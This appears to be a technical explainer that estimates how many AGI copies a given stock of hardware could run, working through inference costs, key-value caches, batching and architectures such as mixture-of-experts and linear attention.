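# How the architecture of future AGI affects the cost of running a copy and estimates of the AI population

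## The division behind every count of AI copies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive work a human professional can do. Like other software, an AGI could run as many copies at once, each working on its own stream of tasks. Forecasters have tried to estimate the AI population, which is the number of copies that a given stock of computing power could run simultaneously. Published estimates range from tens of thousands to billions. Much of that spread comes from how much computing power each copy needs, which depends on the system's architecture, meaning how large the program is, how much of it is used at each step and what it must hold in memory. Since nobody knows which architecture AGI will have, forecasters base this figure on something that exists, usually a current language model and sometimes the human brain.

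The estimates all come down to one division:

> AI population = (hardware stock × share used for inference × utilization) ÷ cost per copy

Stewart Hunter and Taylor, who estimated AI populations in a 2024 project for BlueDot Impact's AI governance course, shorten it to compute ÷ inference per AGI. The longer form is useful because two forecasters can agree on how many chips a company has but disagree widely about how much of that hardware will run copies.

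### The terms

The vocabulary comes from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. These models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. A model computes each new token from its parameters, which are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that the developer adjusted during training by running the model on a very large body of text. Running the finished model is called inference. Training and inference both consist mostly of arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and hardware speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second.

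To produce one token, a model needs about 2 FLOP (a multiplication and an addition) for each parameter it uses. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, so theSum depends on the number of active parameters. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, which implies 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

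Forecasters usually state the hardware stock in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip rated at about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The world's total is much larger, and which figure to use depends on the question. The developer's own chips determine how many copies it could run in its first weeks with AGI. The world's chips matter once other people have the model, or once the developer can afford to rent everyone else's hardware.

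Not all of those chips run copies. Epoch AI allotted about 44% of OpenAI's stock to inference and the rest to training and experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the hardware supplement to a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, divides 2024 compute more finely: 40% for training runs, 33% for serving customers, 20% for generating synthetic training data, and small remainders for experiments, research automation and monitoring. Generating data is also inference, so the inference share is about a third if the population excludes those instances and more than half if it includes them. The share is much smaller if only copies working as AI researchers count. In the same forecast, the company gives them only 6% of its 2027 compute, because more of them would take chips away from the experiments they need to run.

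Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. Epoch AI assumed 5% to 30% for inference. Utilization is low largely because the arithmetic units are idle while data arrives from memory.

The cost per copy is the computing power needed to keep one copy working at a human pace. For a language model, it is FLOP per token multiplied by tokens per second. It can also be measured in bytes of memory or in chips, and for some systems it should be, because memory can limit the number of copies a machine runs long before processing speed does.

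### An example in round numbers

This example assumes a company whose hardware roughly matches Epoch AI's picture of OpenAI: a million H100-equivalents, half of them running models, at 10% utilization. It also assumes that the AGI is a language model with 100 billion active parameters and that a human working pace is 10 tokens per second.

- Computing power for copies: 1,000,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 10^20 FLOP/s
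- Cost per copy: 100 billion × 2 × 10 = 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s
- AI population: 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^12) = 50 million copies

The number of copies also depends on the model. The same chips run 5 million copies of a model with a trillion active parameters, but only 100,000 if AGI needs 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, a common estimate of what the human brain does. The highest figure is 500 times the lowest.

The calculation is shorter when it starts from a measured throughput, which already accounts for utilization and compute per token. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) puts the output of one H100 at 2,000 tokens per second and the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3 70B at 24,000 chips. If each copy generates 40 tokens per second, the cluster could run 24,000 × 2,000 ÷ 40, or 1.2 million copies. The post then assumes that the same ratios will hold for an AGI, but a change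 of architecture could alter them.

### What counts as one copy

Copies in this sense can share one stored set of parameters, which can serve many tasks in parallel. Engineers call this batching, and cheap inference depends on it. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run GPT-4 on about 300,000 tasks at once. He added that the company would not have had the memory to store 300,000 sets of the model's parameters. With batching, it would not have needed that many.

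The boundary between one copy and the next is also not always clear. An AGI might run as a single central system that starts and stops processes on thousands of machines as work arrives, so "one" AGI could do the work of a whole firm. The essayist Gwern, commenting on devrandom's post, compared counting such AGIs to asking how many computers are inside your computer. The usual answer is one, and a more detailed answer is useful only for particular purposes, such as performance or security.

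For this reason many authors count human-equivalents: the amount of AI work that matches one human worker, after corrections for speed, hours and skill.

The number of copies depends on how fast each one runs. Davidson pointed out that a developer able to run 10 million AIs at human speed could perhaps instead run 1 million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. The number of copies varies by a factor of 100 across these cases, but the number of human-equivalents stays the same. Ord (2025) uses the same equivalence in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If a system needs 100 times more inference for each task, this can be described as a hundredth as many copies, or as the same number of copies each running 100 times slower. Either way, the AI work done each day, which Ord measures in human-days, falls by a factor of 100.

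In practice, running fewer but much faster copies lowers total output. AI 2027 considers a 10-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips. If the chips hold as many copies as memory allows, they run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, or nearly 20 million tokens per second in total. If they are set up for speed, they run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each, or about 1.35 million in total, roughly a fifteenth as much. These are the two extremes, and a developer would probably choose something in between.

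The correction for hours is simpler. A person works about 8 hours a day and a data centre runs for 24, so each copy at human speed does the work of three people. Epoch AI converts a human thinking speed of 380 words per minute into about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day. Dividing a company's daily token output by that figure already includes the factor of three, so multiplying by three again would count the extra hours twice.

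The uncertainty is mainly about skill, because an AI token may be worth more or less than a token of human thought. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's reading of tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. By Epoch AI's figures, a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour of thinking, so the model needed about 3 to 33 times as many. In translation, however, the model needs far fewer tokens than a person.

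In the round-number example, 50 million copies become 150 million human-equivalents after the correction for hours worked. If the AGI needs ten tokens where a person needs one, the number falls to 15 million human-equivalents.

### Where architecture enters

Architecture directly affects the cost per copy through the number of active parameters and the memory each copy occupies. It also affects the other terms in the division, though less obviously.

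The size of the training run affects the count because many estimates take the hardware stock to be the cluster that trained the model, and that cluster is as large as the training method requires. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT models would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. Training then takes 100 times the compute and running takes ten times, so the number of copies that the training cluster can support rises tenfold per generation. An AGI that learned from far less data would reverse the effect. Its developer might need only a modest cluster for training and so have few chips to run copies on. devrandom lists this possibility among the counterpoints to the post's thesis.

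Architecture also determines which hardware can run a model and how well. Rated FLOP/s is a poor guide when memory is the constraint, so AI 2027 counts chips in that case by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads from its memory. Measured growth in total capacity also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

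A developer can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer. A system that reaches human level this way uses little computation per token but a lot per task. Larger models also increase the computation needed per task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) expects hardware, investment and better algorithms together to increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. But it warns that more advanced AIs might each need much more computing power, and that developers may use a large part of the increase for research or simulations.

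### Why forecasters want the number

The most common reason is economic. Epoch AI sets out the argument that labour limits growth, and that while nobody can double the human population in a year, companies have been doubling their stocks of AI chips. If AIs could fully substitute for workers, the workforce would grow as fast as the stock of chips. The initial effect depends on how many AIs can run. Stewart Hunter and Taylor observe that if AGI is expensive to run, the world just after its arrival could look virtually unchanged, whereas 100 million AGIs as productive as typical American workers would come close to doubling a US full-time workforce of 135 million. Ord adds that if the first human-level systems cost more to run than people cost to employ, researchers could have time to study them, and world leaders to see them demonstrated, before they have transformative effects.

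AI research is a special case because its human workforce is tiny. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. If those AI researchers made AI better and cheaper to run, their number would grow, and each advance could speed up the next. The estimate holds only if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems. If AGI were a thousand times more expensive, the AI workforce would shrink to the size of the existing human one. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that progress would not speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the computing power that experiments need.

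The compute needed to run each copy also affects whether AGI could stay confined to a few data centres. Training works best with the chips in one place, but inference spreads easily across many sites, and Ord notes that a shift of spending towards inference would make it harder for governments to keep track of frontier models by watching the largest facilities. Expensive copies would be harder to spread, though, because a thief who stole the model's parameters would still have to pay to run it, and at any serious scale that could cost more than the training did. The thief could start a population almost anywhere if each copy fit on a single server, but if each one needed a warehouse of chips, the owners of such warehouses would decide how many copies ran.

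### Three ways of counting

Forecasters do this division in one of three ways. Davidson and devrandom divide the capacity of the hardware that trained a model by what one copy of that model needs to run. Epoch AI divides the tokens a company's models can process in a day by either the tokens a person processes in a working day or the tokens a model uses to do a day's worth of human tasks. Others divide the available FLOP/s by an estimate of the human brain's computing power.

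## What it costs to run one copy of a language model

The cost of running one copy of a language model follows fairly directly from the size of the model and the specifications of the chip. However, a chip comes near its rated speed only while it serves hundreds of copies at once, and fewer copies fit on it as the text each one is working with gets longer.

### Prefill and decode

Today's language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama 2 70B). Each layer multiplies the numbers that represent a token by its own parameters, also called weights. Each layer also applies attention, which compares the token with every earlier token and draws information from the relevant ones. Every token therefore has a key, which the model uses in the comparison, and a value, which holds the information to pass on.

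The model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. The server stores the resulting keys and values in the chip's memory as the key-value cache. Without this cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text each time it added a token.

In the next stage, called decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. Each token takes the same arithmetic as in prefill, apart from attention, which is a small share of the total while the text is short. But each decode step also has to read a lot of data from memory. An H100 has 80 GB of main memory but only about 50 MB of fast on-chip cache, which is too small to hold a large model's weights. The chip therefore has to read the weights from main memory again at every step, along with the key-value cache of the copy that is writing.

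Prefill also has to read the weights, but one read serves thousands of tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the difference for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds. An 8,000-token prompt needs one read, while a 1,000-token reply needs a thousand, which take 868 milliseconds in total. Arithmetic therefore usually limits the speed of prefill, and memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of decode.

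### The time for one decode step

Batching reduces the cost of all this reading. If a server advances many copies by one token at the same moment, they can share a single reading of the weights. They cannot share their key-value caches, because each copy is working on its own text. With "batch" for the number of copies that the server advances together, the time for one step is roughly:

> step time ≈ max [ 2 × active parameters × batch ÷ FLOP/s , (weight bytes + batch × cache bytes per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth ] + communication time

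The formula uses the larger of the arithmetic time and the memory time, rather than their sum, because a chip can fetch the next layer's weights while it computes the current layer. Communication time arises only when a model is spread over several chips. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a detailed cost model on this formula. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's AI chips, derives a version without the communication term in *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, a 2026 blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

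Each copy gets one token per step, so its speed is 1 ÷ step time. The hardware's total output is batch size ÷ step time.

### A 70-billion-parameter model on an H100

We assume a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each, running on an H100. The H100 is rated at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s and reads 3.35 TB per second from memory. We ignore the key-value cache for now.

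- Memory time per step: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 20.9 milliseconds, whatever the batch
- Arithmetic time per step: 2 × 70 billion ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 0.07 milliseconds for each copy in the batch

The two are equal at a batch of about 300.

| Batch | Step time | Tokens/s per copy | Tokens/s in total | Share of rated FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 48 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 20.9 ms | 48 | 1,400 | 10% |
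| 300 | 21 ms | 48 | 14,300 | 100% |
| 600 | 42 ms | 24 | 14,300 | 100% |

In this idealised case, adding copies costs nothing extra up to 300, because the chip has to read the weights anyway and its arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Above 300, each additional copy slows the others, and total output stays at its ceiling of about 14,000 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second per copy, the human pace assumed in the round-number example, one chip could run about 1,400 copies.

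The figure of 300 does not depend on the size of the model. The time to do the arithmetic and the time to read the weights are both proportional to the number of parameters, so that number cancels out and leaves the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Pope put this ratio at about 300 for most AI chips and said it was reasonably stable across recent Nvidia generations. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token need larger batches, because the chip reads many weights that any one copy does not use. Pope estimates that serving such a model without batching can cost a thousand times as much per token.

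Measurements show the same pattern, but less cleanly. When NVIDIA tested Llama 3.1 70B on a DGX H100 server, a single user received 75 tokens per second. With 250 simultaneous users, the server produced about 6,430 tokens per second in total, 85 times as many, but the time per token for each user rose from 13 to 35 milliseconds.

### The key-value cache

The example so far leaves out the cache, which is reasonable only for very short texts. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per token in each layer, each made up of 128 one-byte numbers. The cache then takes about 164 KB per token. A copy whose context (the prompt and everything written since) is 8,000 tokens long, or about 6,000 words, needs 1.3 GB for its cache, and one with 100,000 tokens needs 16 GB.

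At every step, the chip has to read the entire cache of every copy in the batch. With a context of about 1,400 tokens, this takes 0.07 milliseconds per copy, the same time as the arithmetic. With longer contexts, the reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip cannot reach its ceiling of 14,000 tokens per second however many copies it serves. According to Pope, beyond the length at which the two times are equal, doubling the context roughly halves the share of the chip's arithmetic capacity that the model can use.

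The cache also takes up space. Baseten, a company that hosts models for customers, notes that a 70-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter leaves only about 10 GB free on an 80 GB H100. In the example, that is room for seven copies with 8,000-token contexts. Operators therefore spread the model over several chips, so that they store the weights once and use the remaining memory for caches. An eight-chip server has 640 GB, of which 570 GB is left for caches. If the operator fills it completely, the formula gives these results before any time for communication:

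| Context per copy | Cache per copy | Copies per chip | Tokens/s per chip | Share of rated FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 1.3 GB | 54 | 2,280 | 16% |
| 32,000 tokens | 5.2 GB | 14 | 570 | 4% |
| 100,000 tokens | 16.4 GB | 4 | 180 | 1.3% |

In all three rows, each copy runs at about 42 tokens per second because the chips need 24 milliseconds to read their full memory once. Pope observes that this time has stayed near 20 milliseconds for many generations of memory, and he puts it at about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the operator fills the memory, each copy therefore runs at roughly 40 to 70 tokens per second, several times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought (about 8 tokens per second). Slowing the copies down would not make room for more unless the operator moved idle caches out of the chips' memory, so it is simplest to treat four fast copies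 with 100,000-token contexts as doing the work of 18 copies at 10 tokens per second.

An AGI doing professional work would probably need long contexts, since it would have to keep track of documents, code and its own earlier reasoning. Erdil gives the example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters and a cache of about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips have to read 36 GB of cache for each new token. Once a batch exceeds seven copies, the caches take longer to read than the model. At $2 per hour for an H100, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens. Erdil estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than three times the size, costs $1.31 per million tokens in total at short contexts.

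Longer prompts also increase the work of prefill, because the model has to compare each token with all the earlier ones. In Epoch AI's 2026 model, which includes both effects, the same chips produce 40 times less output when prompts grow 16-fold, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Heavy cache compression, which Kimi K2.6 already uses, is one of several designs that change how fast the cost of running a model grows with context.

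### Faster copies mean fewer copies

Speed became valuable when models began to reason at length and work through tasks in many steps. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, developers once considered 10 tokens per second good enough because people read at about that speed. In May 2026, leading models ran at about 30 to 60 tokens per second in Epoch AI's spot checks.

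An operator can speed up each copy by running fewer at once, which leaves fewer caches to read at each step. But even a single copy on one H100 cannot exceed 48 tokens per second in the example, because the chip still needs 21 milliseconds to read all 70 GB of weights for each token. To go faster, the operator has to divide the model among more chips. Eight H100s together can read the weights in 2.6 milliseconds.

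Communication then becomes the limit. When chips share a model, each holds only part of every weight matrix, so after each multiplication they have to exchange partial results and add them up. Erdil counts four such exchanges per layer. Each has a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds, even if the chips send almost no data, and starting each calculation takes about 4 microseconds more. In a model with 80 layers, these delays add up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Adding chips reduces the time spent reading weights but increases the time spent on exchanges, so beyond a certain number, more chips make the model slower.

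Erdil's model searches over batch sizes, numbers of chips and ways of dividing the work to find the highest speed at each cost. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights, the maximum is 189 tokens per second, on 24 H100s. For GPT-4, the maximum is 106 tokens per second on 460 chips, based on a published description of its architecture that OpenAI has not confirmed. Both figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. This can roughly double the large model's speed at the same cost per token.

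Running a model at the highest speed is very expensive. Erdil also calculates a more economical setting, chosen to fit how customers seem to value speed, in which seven H100s serve 136 copies of the same 70-billion-parameter model at 107 tokens per second each. At that setting, 24 chips would serve about 470 copies, while the fastest setting uses all 24 for one copy. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a dense model could serve a few more copies near its top speed with little delay. Even so, an operator who chooses the highest speed gives up most of the copies and less than doubles the speed of those that remain.

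SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, runs ongoing serving tests called InferenceX. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives the best results measured up to May 2026 for prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The firm's throughput figures include prompt tokens, so only about one token in nine is output. Dividing the output tokens per second by each copy's speed gives the approximate number of copies writing at any moment.

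| Speed of each copy | Tokens/s per chip, prompt included | Output tokens/s per chip | Copies writing per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens/s | 1,388 | 154 | 5.1 |
| 50 tokens/s | 982 | 109 | 2.2 |
| 75 tokens/s | 647 | 72 | 1.0 |
| 100 tokens/s | 249 | 28 | 0.3 |

Going from the slowest to the fastest setting makes each copy 3.3 times faster, but it cuts total output by a factor of 5.6 and the number of copies by a factor of almost 19. Prices suggest a similar tradeoff. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Pope's lecture, says some companies sell a fast mode with 2.5 times the speed at six times the price. If price is proportional to cost, a chip in fast mode produces a sixth as many tokens and serves a fifteenth as many copies.

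Larger models are also slower. Erdil finds that the practical top speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its parameter count, so a model with 100 times as many parameters runs about a tenth as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this rule closely, with best times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B reached 400 tokens per second on Nvidia hardware in 2024, so the rule predicts about 11 tokens per second for a dense model of 10 trillion parameters. That model is far larger than any in the data, and different chips or a sparser model would change the estimate. But if AGI required a dense model of that size on hardware like today's, its developer might be unable to run copies much faster than people think, which would largely rule out running a smaller, faster population.

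### Utilization in practice

Epoch AI based its assumption of 5% to 30% utilization partly on its own estimates for Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Figures from other models and measurements mostly fall in the same range, although they do not all measure utilization the same way.

Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, with 16-bit weights and short contexts, uses about 17% of a chip's maximum sustained speed during decode, and he expects 50% or more during prefill. He notes that this ratio of about three to one matched the ratio between OpenAI's prices for output and input tokens at the time. He assumes a chip can sustain at most 70% of its rated speed, so his 17% is about 12% of the rated speed.

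For 8-bit models, utilization can be calculated from measured throughput as tokens per second × 2 × active parameters ÷ rated FLOP/s. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200* reports that an H100 processes 1,848 tokens per second, including prompts, when each user receives 38 tokens per second, which is 13% utilization. Utilization falls to 8% at 58 tokens per second per user and 6% at 78. Memory limits account for some of the loss. On the same page, the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more and faster memory, processes 79% more tokens at 38 tokens per second per user and more than twice as many at 58 and 78.

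Only about 205 of the H100's 1,848 tokens per second are output, far below the 2,280 that the formula gave for a full server with 8,000-token contexts. Much of the difference comes from prefill (processing the prompt), which that calculation left out. Prefill for an 8,000-token prompt takes 0.56 seconds of an H100's time at full rated speed, and about 1.1 seconds at the 50% that Erdil expects. Writing 1,000 tokens at 2,280 per second takes 0.44 seconds, so for requests like this the chip spends more time on the prompt than on the reply. An estimate of the AI population that counts only output tokens will be too high, unless the copies rarely take in new text.

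Operators can avoid some of this work by keeping the caches of prompts they have already processed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported that 56% of its input tokens over one day came from stored caches, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. DeepSeek's figures are among the few from a service with real customers. Each server of H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China, produced about 14,800 output tokens per second, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. With eight chips per server and 37 billion active parameters, that is about 7% of the chips' rated speed.

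The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s, with prefill and decode on separate machines. With 2,000-token prompts, each eight-chip server processed 52,300 input tokens per second in prefill or generated 22,300 output tokens per second in decode. These rates correspond to about 24% utilization in prefill and 10% in decode.

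Newer hardware may do better. Epoch AI compared its 2026 model's predictions with 111 test runs from InferenceX and found that, before correction, the model overestimated throughput by a factor of five on average, with smaller errors at high throughput. Epoch got the best fit by assuming that chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and that every step loses another 5 milliseconds to communication and other delays. The corrected model predicts that a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts would produce about 400,000 output tokens per second. Counting the work of processing prompts, the rack would run at about a third of its rated 4-bit speed. This is an extrapolation, because the tests used much smaller systems than a full rack.

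For short and medium contexts, utilization of 5% to 30% is a reasonable assumption, and 10% is a fair single value for H100-class chips. That value is too optimistic for copies that generate text with very long contexts, unless their caches are much smaller than in the 70-billion-parameter example, where utilization was about 1% at 100,000 tokens.

All these figures assume that there is enough work to keep the chips busy. In *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) sent requests at different rates to three open models on H100s. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 per second, on the same hardware. Across the configurations tested, output at the lowest rate cost between 17.5 and 36.3 times as much as at full load, because the batches were small and each read of the weights served fewer requests.

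This penalty matters for a company whose customers log off at night, but much less for the size of an AI population, because a developer with AGI could fill any idle capacity with its own work, such as research.

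## Design choices that change the cost of a copy

The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples uses every parameter for every token and stores separate keys and values for every token it has read. Leading open models now do neither, which reduces both the arithmetic per token and the cache per copy. Researchers are also testing models that write several tokens in one pass, or that run each token through the same layers several times. Each design changes a different term of the decode formula. Most of the savings depend on many copies sharing one set of weights, so copies that changed their own weights as they learned could lose those savings.

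### Mixture-of-experts

Each transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and the feed-forward part usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) dates Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, to July 2026. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that process every token.

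A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters to process each token, but it has to store all of its parameters. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for its larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Processing one token takes about 100 billion FLOP, about 1/33 of what a dense model of the same total size would need.

That ratio overstates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably be more capable. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and compared models of equal quality. A mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters matched a dense model with 6.1 billion when both were trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model needed less than a seventh of the computation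 but nearly three times the memory for its weights. The saving in computation grew as training compute increased and the share of active experts fell, so it may be larger for frontier models.

Different copies use different experts, so a server with many copies ends up reading almost all of them at every step. If the router spread tokens evenly, a batch would touch this share of the experts:

> share of experts read = 1 − (1 − active experts ÷ total experts)^batch

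If a router picks 8 of 256 experts at random for each token, a batch of 32 uses 64% of the experts on average and a batch of 64 uses 87%. *XShare* (2026) reports 62% and 95% at those batch sizes. A batch uses fewer experts when the router favours some of them, as in *SlimWise* (2026), where a batch of 64 read about 75% of a 60 GiB expert pool.

Meanwhile, each expert processes few tokens each time its weights are read. *FORGE* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that with 32 copies, an expert in DeepSeek-V3.2 processes one token per step on average. In the paper's tests on an H100, the largest expert matrices reached half the chip's arithmetic capacity only at about 512 tokens per expert, which corresponds to a batch of 16,384. The dense model in the earlier example reached its ceiling at a batch of about 300.

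Ordinary chat traffic rarely fills such a batch, but an AI population in the millions could if the caches fit in memory. The 70-billion-parameter model needs 164 KB of cache per token. At that rate, 16,384 copies with 8,000-token contexts would need 21 TB of cache, or the memory of about 270 H100s. The full benefit of a mixture of experts therefore depends on a small cache.

The weights also take up a lot of memory. In the five open mixtures that Moon and colleagues examined, they occupy 31 to 742 GB at one byte per parameter, and only the smallest fits on one H100. The operator has to spread each of the others over several chips, which then exchange tokens at every step. Storing some parameters elsewhere can save space on the chips. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that keeps 196 billion parameters in lookup tables in the server's ordinary memory. The most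 recent two to four tokens determine which entries the model needs, so the server can fetch those entries in advance.

Very sparse models appear to lose more in reasoning than in knowledge. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) trained small mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. Adding experts steadily raised accuracy on trivia questions, but accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell, even though the models kept getting better at predicting their training text. Among models that predicted text equally well, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra computation at test time removed the difference.

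Part of the problem is a shortage of data. In those experiments, reasoning performance peaked at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting all the experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which is also about 20 per parameter, so a mixture several times larger might need more text than its developer has. Repeating text may not help much, since *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures overfit more to repeated data than dense models do. The experiments used models far smaller than any AGI candidate, but they suggest that a developer cannot keep cutting active parameters without weakening the model's reasoning.

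### Compressed and sparse attention

A smaller cache shortens each decode step and leaves memory for more copies. Techniques that only reduce how much of the cache is read at each step don't increase the number of copies that fit in memory.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes three ways to shrink the cache, and their effects multiply. A model can store less for each token in each layer, merge several neighbouring tokens into one entry, or let several layers use the same entries. The 70-billion-parameter example already uses the first, because its attention units share eight sets of keys and values per layer.

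*DeepSeek-V4* adds a step that merges neighbouring tokens. Some layers compress the text moderately and then use sparse attention, attending only to the entries that a small scoring network selects as most relevant. Other layers compress the text much more and attend to the whole compressed text. Every layer also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache of DeepSeek-V3.2, although it has more active parameters. Its cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design that stores eight sets of keys and values at 16 bits per number.

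DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, also shares entries between layers and stores most of them in 4 bits. It needs 890 bytes per token, 1/184 of what the 70-billion-parameter model needs, plus a fixed amount for the most recent tokens. It attends to only a limited selection of entries, so its computation per token rises by just a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

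With 100,000 tokens of context, an eight-chip H100 server had room for about 35 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model and produced 180 tokens per second per chip. If the model's cache took only 890 bytes per token, which is hypothetical, the server would have room for 6,400 copies. The chips' arithmetic speed, rather than memory, would then limit output, and the theoretical output would rise to about 14,300 tokens per second per chip, roughly 80 times as much.

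*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* also reduces the computation needed to read prompts, which can take more of a chip's time than writing replies. The upper half of the model's layers builds its long-range cache from the lower half's output, so most prompt tokens need to pass through only the lower half. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading (prefill) and 16 billion when writing (decode). Copies that mostly read documents, code and tool output would benefit most.

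DeepSeek reports only marginal losses from the 4-bit cache, though it kept 8 bits for the most recent tokens, where lower precision did more harm. In DeepSeek's own tests, its model solved 74.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 74.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which includes tasks that require expert scientific knowledge, DeepSeek's model scored 31.2% and Opus 5 scored 51.8%. The models differ in size and training as well as in attention, so it is impossible to tell from these results how much of the gap comes from the smaller cache.

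### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size, called the state. In the simplest version, each layer updates its state S with the key k and value v of every new token:

> S(new) = S(old) + v × kᵀ

The state is the same size after ten tokens as after a million. State-space models such as Mamba differ in detail but also have a fixed-size state. With a fixed-size state, the cache bytes per copy in the decode formula do not depend on context length.

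A table of fixed size cannot hold every detail of a long text. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that plain linear attention is worse than ordinary attention at retrieving facts from long contexts and lowers the model's overall quality. Developers therefore build hybrids, in which a minority of layers keep ordinary attention. Qwen3.5-397B has three linear layers for each ordinary one and Ring-2.5-1T has seven, according to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). The best ratio is still uncertain. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) reports that when Kimi Linear's developers compared hybrids at equal computation, three to one did best and one to one came close.

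*HYPIC* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where 30 of the 40 layers are linear. Each linear layer holds 1 MiB of state per copy, while each ordinary layer holds 256 MiB at a context of 128,000 tokens. A copy therefore needs about 2.5 GiB, 99% of it for the ten ordinary layers, compared with 10 GiB if all 40 layers were ordinary. A hybrid design thus reduces the memory each copy needs by roughly the ratio of all layers to ordinary ones, and by more if its designers also compress the ordinary layers. In Ring-2.5-1T, compression shrinks the cache about 4.5-fold and the hybrid design about eightfold, for a total of about 36-fold.

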